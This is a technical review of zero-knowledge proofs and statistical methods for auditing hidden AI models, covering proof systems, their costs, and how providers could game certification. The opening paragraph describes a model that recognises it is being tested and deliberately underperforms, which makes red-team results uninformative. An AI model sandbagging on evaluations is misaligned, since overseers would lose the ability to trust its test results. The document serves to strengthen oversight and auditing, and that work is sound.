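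Test results can also share a cause. A model that recognises a test may deliberately underperform, and would then fail at every milestone for the same reason. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that if a model adopts a single strategy once it infers that it is being tested, all the results together reveal nothing beyond that strategy. Repeating the tests would then extend the clean record without showing what the agent can do.

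## Proving a test result about a model whose weights stay hidden

The certificates for failure-free runs assume that the auditor can trust the test record. If the provider runs the tests on weights that nobody else can see, it could report any result it likes. A zero-knowledge proof can prevent this by showing that the committed model produced the reported score. Cryptographers first did this for small models of particular kinds. An early system, zkDT, took 250 seconds to prove the accuracy of a 23-level decision tree on 5,000 test images, according to *VeriLoRA* (2025).

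### Two systems from 2024

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) introduced ZkAudit, which covers training as well as testing. The provider first commits to its training data. It then trains the model, proves that it carried out each training step correctly on those data, and commits to the final weights. A public source of randomness sets the order of the training examples, so the provider cannot choose it. An auditor can then send any function of the data and weights, and the provider computes the answer and proves that it used the committed versions.

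Without the proof of training, a provider could commit to a clean dataset and train on a different one. But this proof is slow to produce. For MobileNet v2, a small image classifier, proving one training step on one image took between 48 and 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision, while checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues also tested a small recommender system trained on film ratings, and estimated the cost of several audits at cloud-computing prices.

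| Audit | What the provider proves | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Censorship | How highly the recommender ranks an item, to within 5 percentage points | $0.42 |
| Censorship, more precise | The same, to within 1 percentage point | $10.59 |
| Copyright | That none of 1,020 training images closely resembles a rightsholder's image | $108 |
| Counterfactual | How recommendations change if the provider retrains with different inputs or settings | $8,456 |

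Only the counterfactual audit's figure includes the cost of proving training, which that audit requires twice. The censorship audits are cheap because they rank the item against a random sample of 600 or 14,979 others, the sizes that Hoeffding's inequality gives for 90 per cent confidence.

ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture and does not protect against poisoned data (data manipulated before training). If training starts from a public model that someone else trained, the copyright audit covers only the images the provider added, because the commitment does not include the earlier training data.

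*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that proves only test results, not how the model was trained. The system accepts almost any model in a standard file format. The provider runs the model on a public test set and makes a proof for each output. Each proof contains a fingerprint of the weights, so anyone can check that the same model produced all the outputs.

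| Model | Parameters | Time to prove one output | Size of the file the prover needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 30 | 0.1 seconds | 715 KB |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 390 MB |
| Image generator (decoder only) | 1,065,000 | 142 seconds | 16 GB |
| nanoGPT, a small language model | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds | 219 GB |

The language model had a quarter as many parameters as the image generator, but its output took 20 times as long to prove, partly because it performs more operations per output. It also needs a proof for every token it writes. At this speed, a 100-token answer would take 77 hours to prove on one machine, although the provider could write the answer first and then prove the tokens in parallel.

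The provider can publish all the proofs together, which reveals the model's outputs. A rival could use the outputs to train a copy, but an auditor could also use them to look for problems that the test was not designed to find. Alternatively, the provider can make one further proof that reveals only the final score. An auditor who sees only that score cannot discover, to use South and colleagues' example, that a face-recognition system is much more accurate for white and male faces.

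### From an agreed test to a proved score

The system that Liang and colleagues presented in October 2026, zkLLMPoT, handles much larger language models. It has "proof of training" in its name, but it does not prove any training steps, so the cost does not depend on how long training took. The protocol has six steps:

1. The auditor chooses an objective, a rule that turns the model's outputs into one number, and a range of acceptable values. The provider translates the public architecture and the objective into a circuit, a fixed list of additions, multiplications and table lookups.
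2. The provider commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them to the provider, which can no longer adjust the weights to suit them.
4. The provider runs the model on the texts, calculates the score, and commits to the intermediate values in every layer.
5. The provider proves the calculation backwards, from the score through each layer to the test texts.
6. The auditor checks the proof for each layer, checks that the layers fit together, and accepts if the score is in the agreed range.

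The objective can be the usual training loss of a language model, which measures how improbable the model finds a text. For a safety test, the auditor can write harmful requests, each followed by a refusal, and measure the loss on the refusals:

loss = −Σ mᵢ ln p(xᵢ | all earlier tokens).

Here xᵢ is the i-th token, and mᵢ is 1 if the token belongs to the refusal and 0 if it belongs to the request. Suppose a refusal has four tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.9. The loss is about 0.49. If another model gives the first token a probability of 0.05 and the other three the same probabilities as before, its loss is about 3.38. An auditor who accepts losses of up to 1 would pass the first model and fail the second.

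The same circuit supports other tests with small changes to its final steps. The auditor could require a high loss on toxic texts, or compare the losses on texts about two groups of people. The provider could also prove that a model improved on an earlier one, if it has committed to both.

### Checking a matrix product with random numbers

Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication. The proof has to show that the provider did these multiplications correctly, and the auditor must be able to check the proof in less time than repeating them would take.

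Proof systems of this kind use a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide (except by zero). For any prime p, the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 form such a field if one replaces every result with its remainder after division by p. With p = 11, for example, 7 + 6 = 2 and 3 × 4 = 1, so dividing by 3 is the same as multiplying by 4. Liang and colleagues use a prime of about 2^255. They convert each weight to a whole number by multiplying it by a fixed scale and rounding down. With a scale of 1,000, a weight of 0.3728 becomes 372, and −0.25 becomes −250, which is p − 250 in the field.

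Freivalds' check, published in 1977, can detect a wrong matrix product using random numbers. Suppose a prover claims that A × B = C for three n-by-n matrices. The verifier picks a random vector r, calculates A(Br) and Cr, and rejects the claim if they differ. This takes about 3n² multiplications, whereas calculating AB the standard way takes n³. For n = 4,096, the check needs about 1,400 times fewer multiplications.

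Suppose p = 11, A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). The correct product AB, modulo 11, has rows (4, 6) and (10, 1). A cheating prover claims that the last entry is 2.

1. The verifier picks r = (3, 5).
2. It calculates Br = (6, 18), which is (6, 7) in this field.
3. It calculates A(Br) = (20, 46), which is (9, 2).
4. It calculates Cr from the claimed product and gets (42, 40), which is (9, 7).
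5. The second entries, 2 and 7, differ, so the verifier rejects the claim.

The prover would have escaped detection only if the second entry of r had been 0, which has a 1 in 11 chance of happening. In general, a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/p, as *Maverick* (2026) notes in applying the check to language models. With a prime p near 2^255, this probability is negligible.

The prover must not know r before it states the product. If it knew that r was (3, 5), it could claim a bottom row of (4, 9). Both entries are wrong, but 4 × 3 + 9 × 5 = 57, which is 2 in this field, so the check would pass.

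The check saves nothing when B is a single vector, because calculating the product directly takes about as much work. B is a single vector when a language model generates one token at a time for one user. When the model scores a text of 512 tokens, it can process them all together as a matrix.

### The sumcheck protocol

Freivalds' check requires the verifier to know both matrices, but here one of them contains the provider's secret weights. The sumcheck protocol solves this by reducing a claim about the whole product to a claim about a single value from each matrix.

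The protocol first extends each matrix to a polynomial. If the rows and columns of a 2-by-2 matrix M are numbered 0 and 1, the polynomial is

M(x, y) = (1 − x)(1 − y)M₀₀ + (1 − x)yM₀₁ + x(1 − y)M₁₀ + xyM₁₁.

Setting x and y to 0 or 1 gives back the entries of the matrix, but the formula also works for every other number in the field. If C is the correct product, then

C(x, y) = A(x, 0)B(0, y) + A(x, 1)B(1, y).

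The auditor can test this equation at a random point. With the matrices above and the same false entry, the exchange might go as follows:

1. The auditor picks x = 2 and y = 5. The correct value of C(2, 5) is 4, but the provider's false product gives 3, so the provider has to defend 3.
2. An honest provider would send the polynomial g(t) = A(2, t)B(t, 5), which works out as 4 − t − 3t². The auditor would check that g(0) + g(1) equals the claimed value. This sum is 4, so the cheating provider has to send something else. It sends 6 + t + t², whose values at 0 and 1 are 6 and 8. They add up to 14, which is 3, so this check passes.
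3. The auditor picks t = 7. The false polynomial gives 62, which is 7.
4. The provider has to reveal A(2, 7) = 1 and B(7, 5) = 4, and prove that they match its commitments. Their product is 4 instead of 7, so the auditor rejects the claim.

Two different polynomials of degree 2 can agree at two points at most. The false polynomial agrees with the correct one at t = 2 and t = 3, so the provider would have escaped detection at this stage with probability 2/11.

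Larger matrices need more rounds. If A has 4,096 columns, the sum has 4,096 terms, and 12 binary digits are enough to number them. Each round removes one digit, so the auditor receives 12 short polynomials and doesn't have to add up the terms itself. The longest sumcheck that Liang and colleagues need has 23 rounds and polynomials of degree 4, and a false claim passes with probability below 2^−248.

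*SafetyNets* (2017) had already used sumcheck for neural networks running on an untrusted cloud server. In that scheme, the verifier itself checked the final claims about the weights. A provider that wants to hide its weights needs a polynomial commitment, which lets it prove the value of a committed polynomial at one point without revealing the rest. In the example, the provider could use one to prove that B(7, 5) = 4 without showing the entries of B.

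In the protocol as Liang and colleagues describe it, the auditor sees these values. Each one gives an equation about the weights, although a single equation reveals very little about a matrix with millions of entries. Full zero knowledge would require masking these values too, but the paper describes masking only for the commitments and the polynomials sent in each round.

### Lookup tables for everything else

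Language models also use functions that are hard to express with addition and multiplication, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. For these functions, the auditor makes a public table of every allowed input and its correct output, and the provider proves that every input-output pair it used is in the table.

A table for ReLU might contain the pairs (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Suppose the model applied the function to 1, −1 and 1. The provider states how often it used each row, which is once, never and twice. To check this without seeing the inputs, the auditor picks random numbers r and β. Each pair (input, output) becomes the single number input + r × output, and the provider proves that

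Σ 1/(β + sᵢ) = Σ mⱼ/(β + tⱼ),

where the sᵢ are the numbers for the pairs that the provider used, the tⱼ are those for the rows of the table, and mⱼ is the count for row j. If the provider had used the false pair (−1, 1), the left side would contain a term with no match on the right, and the two sides would almost certainly differ. Both sides are sums, so the provider can prove them with sumcheck. The auditor has to build the table itself, because a provider that chose the table could choose the function.

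The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, uses exponentials over a wide range of inputs. A single table of these values would be too large, so Liang and colleagues split each input into digits and use a separate table for each digit. This works because e^(−3.7), for example, is e^(−3) times e^(−0.7). Two tables with 1,000 rows each can then replace one with a million.

The provider joins these proofs into a chain. A claim about the score becomes a claim about the last layer's output, then about that layer's weights and input, and so on back to the test texts. If the score is false, at least one claim in the chain must be false. The auditor checks the final claims against the commitments and the texts it chose. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the chain contains 1,926 arguments. Liang and colleagues estimate that a cheating provider would succeed with a probability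 of about 2^−127.

This estimate assumes that nobody can efficiently solve the discrete logarithm problem, on which the commitments rely. Someone who solved it efficiently could open a commitment to different weights, but still could not learn the original weights from the commitment.

### What Liang and colleagues measured

The experiments used one Nvidia A100 graphics card and texts of 512 tokens. The table gives the results for four openly available models.

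| Model | Parameters | Commit to weights | Prove | Verify | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1.1B | 1.1 billion | 138 s | 53.2 s | 0.42 s | 17.3 MiB |
| OPT-1.3B | 1.3 billion | 175 s | 58.8 s | 0.43 s | 17.0 MiB |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 1.3 billion | 171 s | 41.0 s | 0.41 s | 16.9 MiB |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 206 s | 42.4 s | 0.42 s | 19.9 MiB |

For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving took 131 seconds, and verification still took less than half a second. The provider has to commit to the weights only once, which would take roughly half an hour at that size.

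Liang and colleagues calculated these times by adding up separate timings of the main operations, not by timing complete proofs about the named models. They timed the operations on synthetic numbers with the right dimensions and weighted the results by how often each model uses each operation. They measured the matrix operations directly but estimated some of the other times from curves fitted to smaller measurements. According to the paper's introduction, the prototype joins the operations into a full circuit, but the paper doesn't report the time for a complete run or a safety score for any model.

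Softmax accounted for 56 to 64 per cent of the proving time for the four smaller models. In each layer, a model compares every token with the others several times in parallel. OPT-1.3B makes this comparison 32 times, so a 512-token text produces 32 × 512 × 512, or about 8.4 million, values per layer. Doubling the text's length would quadruple this number.

A realistic safety test would contain many texts. If the provider proved 1,000 refusal examples of 512 tokens each, one at a time, for Llama-1.1B, the listed operations would take about 15 hours. The auditor could check the proofs in about seven minutes, but would have to download 17 gigabytes.

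### A proved score and a safe model

An accepted proof establishes that the committed weights, in the stated architecture, give the stated score on the auditor's texts. Liang and colleagues warn that the proof "should not be read as a broader guarantee about a model's safety". Allen and colleagues similarly distinguish trusting that a program ran as claimed from trusting that it does what people intended. For example, a proof could show that a self-driving car ran the stated program on the stated video, even if the program failed to recognise a stop sign.

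The proof covers a copy of the model with weights rounded to whole numbers, while customers usually get a version that uses floating-point numbers. The difference may be small, but the auditor has to check this separately. In tests by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, always rounding down instead of to the nearest number reduced one image classifier's accuracy from 70.4 to 59.1 per cent. The protocol also reveals the model's architecture, as ZkAudit does.

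The score itself can be misleading. Suppose an auditor scores models by their average loss per token on a 50-token refusal. Model X begins the refusal with probability 0.05 and otherwise complies with the harmful request, but once the refusal has begun, it gives each remaining token a probability of 0.99. Model Y begins the refusal with probability 0.9, but gives each remaining token a probability of 0.93 because it would often choose slightly different words. The average loss is 0.070 for X and 0.073 for Y, so X gets the better score even though it usually complies.

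This happens because the loss scores each token as if the model had already written the earlier ones. The auditor could avoid the problem by scoring only the first few tokens, or by having the model write its own answers and scoring those. The second option is closer to real use, but the provider would have to prove how the model chose each token, and the circuit would have to include a program that detects refusals.

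South and colleagues write that a proved evaluation "is only as useful as the evaluation itself". A model that refuses every request would do well on a test made up only of requests it should refuse, so the auditor needs to test ordinary requests too. As with the planted secrets, a fixed set of prompts can miss the few that cause harm.

A proof can cover more than a list of test cases if the property is simple enough. Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Private*, prove that a hidden classifier gives the same answer for every input within a set distance of a given one. The provider calculates upper and lower limits for each layer's output over that region, then proves that the limits are valid. For a network with 2.9 million parameters, the proof took 5 minutes to generate and 10 seconds to verify. But a small change in the numbers that represent an input is easier to define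 than a harmful request, and no comparable description exists of all the prompts a language model should refuse.

Whether an answer is harmful often depends on human judgement, which the provider cannot write as a circuit. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, therefore treat proofs as evidence about well-defined calculations, which auditors must then assess against legal requirements. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, study a way to share the work of judging. In the simplest version, the auditor draws a random sample of test cases, the provider labels all the model's answers, and the auditor checks a small random part of the labels. This needs no zero-knowledge proof, but the auditor must be able to query the model.

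The provider and the auditor may honestly disagree about some answers. Suppose they disagree completely on 3 per cent of cases and agree on the rest. The protocol Couteau and colleagues designed for this situation then works only if the error the auditor wants to catch in the provider's claimed rate is more than 6 percentage points larger than the error it will tolerate. It therefore cannot distinguish a model that gives harmful answers 1 per cent of the time from one that does so 5 per cent of the time.

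## What it costs to prove a large language model's computation

Liang and colleagues report timings for one pass of a model over a text the auditor supplies. An auditor needs proofs about generated answers to judge what a model writes, and proofs about training to learn how the provider trained it. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) compare the reported costs of both kinds of proof and add their own measurements of six proof systems.

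### From a single pass to whole answers

zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 graphics card to prove a pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Such a pass predicts the next token at every position, but it does not generate any text.

Proving a generated answer one token at a time repeats a lot of work. For a 100-token prompt and a 500-token answer, the provider would prove a pass over 100 tokens, then one over 101, and so on up to 599, for a total of 174,750 token positions. One pass over the finished 600-token text contains the same predictions, so proving only that pass covers about 290 times fewer positions. DeepProve and zkAgent, both from 2026, prove whole answers at once.

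In August 2026 the start-up Attestable reported 53 tokens a second for Gemma 4 31B, a Google model with 31 billion parameters. It used one H100, a newer card than the A100. Six months earlier, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) had described zero-knowledge proofs as infeasible for large models.

The table gives the developers' own figures, which Xia and colleagues converted to seconds per token. The last column shows how long 5 million tokens would take at each rate. GPT-2 is a small language model from 2019.

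| System | Model | Hardware | Seconds per token | 5 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | One A100 | 0.39 | 23 days |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | Server processor | 0.68 | 39 days |
| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2 | Server processor | 0.34 | 20 days |
| DeepProve (2026) | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | Server processor | 0.69 | 40 days |
| zkAgent (2026) | GPT-2 | Server processor | 0.30 | 17 days |
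| Attestable (2026) | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | One H100 | 0.019 | 26 hours |

Xia and colleagues warn against comparing the rows directly, because the systems run on different hardware, round the model's numbers differently and are designed for different levels of security. In the table, Attestable is about 20 times faster per token than zkLLM, with a model more than twice as large. DeepProve looks about as fast as zkLLM, but its models are roughly 50 to 100 times smaller and it uses no graphics card.

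Proving time also depends on the length of the text. When Xia and colleagues ran VeriLoRA, which proves fine-tuning steps, on a 7-billion-parameter model, proving a step took 38 seconds with 64 tokens (0.59 seconds per token) and 253 seconds with 2,048 tokens (0.12 seconds per token). *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports a time for one inference without stating the input length, so Xia and colleagues inferred a length of 32 tokens from the size of the matrices.

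Measured proving speeds can differ even between runs of the same system. Xia and colleagues timed zkLLM's public code on one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model and estimated that proving all 32 layers would take about 25 minutes. The original figure was 13 minutes for a model almost twice as large. Their result for DeepProve was much closer to the reported one, at 57 tokens a minute compared with 64 in the same setting.

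### What Attestable has published

*Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, by the IT company noze, compares Attestable's launch announcement with its technical post. It quotes the announcement as saying that making zero-knowledge proofs practical "was considered impossible. We solved it." The technical post calls the benchmarks alpha results and states two limits: the system handles at most 16,000 tokens of context, one-sixteenth of what Gemma 4 31B supports, and it rounds the numbers in all matrix products to 8-bit integers. It proves the other operations, such as softmax, in floating point.

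The rate of 53 tokens a second is for a single sequence of 16,000 tokens. It rises to 77 with four sequences of 4,000 tokens together. The proofs are 4.35 to 7.92 MiB, and an ordinary processor checks one in 0.16 to 0.65 seconds. Attestable does not report the total time or memory needed for a proof.

It has published much less evidence that an accepted proof can be trusted. As of 12 August 2026, it had not named the proof system or the finite field, published a soundness analysis, or released what others would need to rerun the benchmarks. The post claims 100 bits of security, which roughly means that a cheating provider would need about 2^100 operations to get a false statement accepted. An auditor cannot check this claim without knowing the proof system, and so cannot yet rely on the proofs.

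### Where the time goes

Xia and colleagues found that proving a layer with zkLLM took 249 to 341 times as long as running it. Proving a fine-tuning step with VeriLoRA took 5,000 to 11,000 times as long as running the step. They trace the extra time to four causes.

One reason proofs take so much computation is that they use arithmetic in a finite field. AI chips are built to multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, but many proof systems use field elements of about 256 bits. To multiply two of these elements, a chip that multiplies 32-bit integers has to split each into eight pieces, calculate 64 products, and then reduce the result to a remainder. Some newer systems use fields of 31 to 64 bits, which need far fewer operations.

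The witness is also much larger than the model, because it includes every intermediate value. To prove one fine-tuning step for a 7-billion-parameter model, VeriLoRA allocates about 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory in total, around 200 times the size of the weights in 16-bit form. It fits on an 80-gigabyte card only because it processes one layer at a time. With zkLLM, calculating the witness took 32 per cent of the proving time for 1,024 tokens and 44 per cent for 2,048.

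The provider then has to commit to these values and later open the commitments by proving what they contain at points the auditor picks. In one hash-based scheme, committing to 268 million numbers and proving a statement about them takes 463 seconds on a server processor. When texts are long, opening the commitments to the weights takes less time than opening those to the intermediate values. In VeriLoRA, opening the commitments to a 7-billion-parameter model's weights took about 11.5 seconds whether the input had 64 tokens or 2,048, while the time for the intermediate values rose from 6 to 55 seconds.

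Finally, a proof may not fit in memory. Proving a fine-tuning step for a 13-billion-parameter model with 2,048 tokens required more memory than a 40-gigabyte GPU has, but took 327 seconds on an 80-gigabyte one. DeepProve used 260 gigabytes of main memory to prove 1,024 tokens with a model of only 270 million parameters, and Xia and colleagues could not get it to run a 7-billion-parameter model in any configuration.

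Several things make proving slow, so speeding up one part may save little time overall. A design called Chimera makes the sumcheck calculations eight times faster, but the whole proof only 1.3 to 1.6 times faster. Xia and colleagues made four changes to zkLLM's code that should have saved time, but the proving time for one layer fell only from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds.

### A budget for 10,000 answers

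Suppose an auditor wants proofs for 10,000 answers of 500 tokens each. At 53 tokens a second, proving all 5 million tokens takes one H100 about 26 hours. If the card rents for $2 an hour, the proofs cost about $52.

If none of the answers is harmful, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 0.03 per cent on the rate of harmful answers to questions drawn in the same way. A bound of 1 per cent needs 300 answers, which take 47 minutes to prove. A bound of one in a million needs 3 million answers, which would take 328 days to prove on one H100, or one day on 328 of them. At the same price, this would cost about $16,000, which a company that trains large models can afford.

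The real figure would probably be higher. The calculation ignores the prompts, and if each prompt also has 500 tokens, the proving time may double. Attestable measured its rate on long sequences, so short answers could take longer per token to prove unless the provider proves many of them together. Separate proofs for 10,000 answers would total at least 45 gigabytes and take the auditor between half an hour and two hours to check.

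Someone also has to judge the answers, and an auditor who is allowed to read them can do this without a proof. If the provider wants to keep the answers secret, it also has to prove the judge's computation. If the judge is another language model of similar size, that proof could take as much computation as proving the answers.

### Larger models, mixtures of experts and long runs

If proving time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, proving the same 10,000 answers from a model with 405 billion parameters would take one H100 about two weeks. But the weights would fill 405 gigabytes at 8 bits each, and an H100 typically has 80 gigabytes of memory. The provider would have to load the model piece by piece or divide the layers among many cards. The layers can be divided because each can have its own proof, provided that the output of one layer matches the input of the next.

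Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts. In each layer, a small network called a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. The computation needed to prove the arithmetic depends mainly on the number of active parameters, so it is far less than for a model that uses a trillion parameters for every token.

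With a mixture-of-experts model, the provider still has to commit to all the weights and will use most of them during an audit. If a layer has 256 experts and each token uses eight, a 500-token answer will use nearly every expert, as long as the router spreads tokens evenly. The proof also has to show that the router picked the experts with the highest scores. Rounding can cause larger errors than in an ordinary model, because a tiny change in two nearly equal scores can send the token to a different expert.

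*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) describes a design for proving the computation of DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. The design cuts each matrix into small segments, proves each segment separately and merges the proofs in pairs until one remains. The size of the final proof does not depend on the size of the model, and the provider can reuse the proofs about the weights for later questions. Wang used the design to build ZK-DeepSeek, a version of the model whose answers a provider can prove.

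Long agent runs are harder to prove. An agent that takes 1,000 steps of 300 tokens produces a record of 300,000 tokens, more than 18 times Attestable's limit. In a layer where the model compares every token with all earlier ones, 18 times the length requires over 300 times as many comparisons. The agent also receives text from websites and other tools, and a proof can show how the model responded to that text but not that those sources sent it.

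The provider could commit to the whole run and prove only the stretches that the auditor picks afterwards. This saves a lot of work but weakens the guarantee. If the provider altered one stretch out of 100 and the auditor picks ten at random, the auditor has only a 10 per cent chance of finding the alteration.

### Proving a frontier training run

Training is harder to prove than inference because, as Allen and colleagues point out, training takes a very long time and each step builds on the last. Liang and colleagues cite a proving time of about 15 minutes per step for Kaizen, an earlier system, on an image classifier. VeriLoRA's developers report 122 to 249 seconds per step for language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, but only for fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the main weights unchanged. At 249 seconds each, 10,000 steps would take about 29 days to prove on one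 card.

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed a design for checking the pre-training of the largest models, the long first stage that sets all the weights. Laws such as the EU's AI Act impose duties on models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, and regulators have to take the company's word for the amount. The design works as follows:

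1. Before training, the company publishes a commitment to its training procedure, the initial weights and the dataset.
2. At each training step, it publishes fingerprints of six sets of intermediate values per layer. A device that the auditor trusts fingerprints the messages between the machines, which gives independent evidence that the computation took place.
3. The auditor signs the end of this record, then reveals a random seed that it had committed to before training. The seed determines which steps and values to check.
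4. For each chosen step, the company reloads the stored weights, repeats the calculation and proves that the chosen values follow from the committed ones.

The proof covers the floating-point operations that the chips performed. Most earlier systems instead prove a whole-number version of the model, although *Zero-Knowledge AI Inference with High Precision* (Riasi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had already used floating-point numbers for inference. Floating-point results depend on the order of the operations. If a computer keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Freivalds' check calculates a product in a different order, so it would reject correct results.

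Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore have the proof recompute individual entries of each matrix product in the original order. Recomputing every entry would take far too long, so the auditor picks 4,605 at random. If at least 1 per cent of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is at most about 10^−20. But a single wrong entry among the 33 million in a typical product would almost certainly go unnoticed.

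Every chip must also produce exactly the same bits when the company repeats a step, which slows training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured this slowdown, but most of their other figures are calculations for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, with a training budget of $100 million.

| Quantity | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown from repeatable training | 1.6% with 2,048-token texts, 8.2% with 8,192 | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight H100s |
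| Loss of bandwidth when chips within a machine combine results repeatably | 64% to 89% | Measured in a separate communication test |
| Total slowdown of training | About 2% to 10% | Estimated from the first measurement and an assumed cost of fingerprinting |
| Proof of one complete training step | About 7 hours on 1,024 graphics cards, or $14,000 | Calculated |
| 10,610 checks, only ten of them of complete steps, in a run of 100,000 steps | $326,000 | Calculated |
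| Time until a deployable proof of concept | About 36 months | Forecast |

The cost estimates assume that a card can prove a million elementary constraints per second and that each multiplication with its addition needs 90 constraints. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that the first number may be optimistic and that the second could be anywhere from 50 to 150. Nobody has yet done the hardest part, which is to produce a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation (the calculation that determines how to change each weight) in native floating point, even for a million-parameter language model. If there were a fundamental obstacle to this, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would have to redesign the protocol.

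The design does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, training across several data centres or reinforcement learning after pre-training. The last gap matters for a safety audit because developers often use reinforcement learning to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. For now, the proposal is best suited to checking how much computation a company used.

### What a proof assumes, and for how long

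Cryptographers formally call all these proofs arguments, because they assume that a cheating provider cannot solve certain mathematical problems. The commitments in zkLLM and VeriLoRA use elliptic curves and are binding only if the discrete logarithm problem is hard. The problem is to find the exponent x for which g^x = h, given g and h in a suitable number system. A sufficiently large quantum computer could solve it.

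Hash-based commitments rely instead on nobody being able to find two inputs with the same hash, and cryptographers expect this to hold even against quantum computers. Xia and colleagues compared both types on one block of a language model. The hash-based proof was about seven times larger, but took a third less time to make and less than half as long to check. Part of the difference may come from the smaller field that the hash-based version used.

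Some systems, including DeepProve, also need a setup in which someone generates a secret number and then deletes it. Anyone who kept the number could forge proofs of false statements, so the auditor should not let the provider run the setup alone.

These assumptions have to hold for different lengths of time. Soundness has to hold when the auditor checks the proof. If someone learns to solve discrete logarithms in 2040, they can forge new proofs, but that wouldn't mean a provider could have cheated in 2026. The auditor should still keep a dated record of what it checked, because nobody could then tell an old proof from a new forgery. The commitment to the weights has to remain binding for as long as people use it to check which model the provider is running.

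Secrecy has to last much longer, since anyone who receives a commitment and a proof can store them and wait for better attacks. Model weights may lose most of their commercial value within a few years, but if the witness contains users' conversations, a medical question in them could remain sensitive for the rest of someone's life.

A provider can avoid this risk with a perfectly hiding commitment, such as the one Liang and colleagues use, which keeps the weights secret even from someone with unlimited computing power. No commitment can be both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding, so this one's security against cheating depends on an unproved assumption. That suits an audit, because security against cheating needs to last for less time than secrecy. The rest of the proof needs the same secrecy protection, because otherwise its messages could reveal the weights once someone breaks the cryptography.

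## Why the test data must be chosen after the model is fixed

An auditor learns from a proved score how the committed model did on one set of questions. The score may not carry over to other questions if the provider knew the set before fixing the weights. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a provider who knows the audit data in advance can get a model certified at over 99 per cent accuracy that scores below 30 per cent on fresh data from the same distribution, even though the cryptography is sound. The paper proves this for decision trees and describes its evidence for neural networks as preliminary. But the problem can affect a proof about any kind of model, because it lies in what the certificates claim.

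### A score on a dataset and a property of a model

Luck and colleagues use the example of an insurance company whose model approves or denies claims. The company saves money by denying claims, so an auditor wants evidence that the model is accurate. A zero-knowledge proof can establish that the committed model was wrong on at most 5 per cent of 1,000 particular claims, but the auditor wants to know whether the same limit holds for the claims that customers will file.

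Let h be the model, S a test set of n examples, each with an input x and a correct answer y, and D the distribution that real cases come from. The two error rates are

sample error = (number of examples in S with h(x) ≠ y) / n,

true error = Pr[h(x) ≠ y] for a new example (x, y) from D.

Soundness, as cryptographers usually define it, applies to a fixed statement that includes the test set S. It guarantees that the provider has not lied about the sample error. To infer the true error of the model h from the sample error, the auditor needs a statistical argument, which works only if S is independent of h. If the provider saw even part of S before choosing h, the argument can fail. A proof that the provider trained the model correctly does not help, because the provider also chose the training data.

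Luck and colleagues therefore define a secure certification protocol by what it guarantees about the distribution. Besides completeness, binding and zero knowledge, the protocol must satisfy a new property, relaxed knowledge soundness. This means that, except with a small probability, a provider that passes knows a model that matches the commitment and has a slightly weaker version of the audited property on the distribution. The guarantee has to be weaker because a sample of practical size cannot reliably distinguish a true error just below the limit from one just above it.

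### Commit, sample, prove

The repair is a matter of order:

1. The provider commits to its model.
2. The auditor draws n fresh examples from D, independently of one another and of the model, and sends them to the provider.
3. The provider proves in zero knowledge that the committed model's error on these examples is below the pass mark.
4. Once the model is in use, the provider proves that its answers to customers come from the model behind the same commitment.

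Liang and colleagues use the same order for language models, with the commitment before the test texts.

Luck and colleagues prove that the chance of certifying a bad model is at most about κ + p, where κ is the chance that a provider fools the proof system and p is the chance that a bad model passes because of a lucky sample. Liang and colleagues put the chance of a successful forgery in their system at about 2^−127, while an auditor might accept a p of 1 per cent, so almost all the risk would come from the sample.

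The security proof has to rule out a provider that commits without settling on one model. Suppose we run the provider twice, starting just after it commits, with a new test set each time. Whenever it convinces the auditor, the proof system's guarantee lets us extract the model it used. If the two runs give different models, the provider has opened one commitment in two ways, which the commitment's binding property rules out. If they give the same model, that model has passed a test drawn independently of it, so the usual statistical analysis applies.

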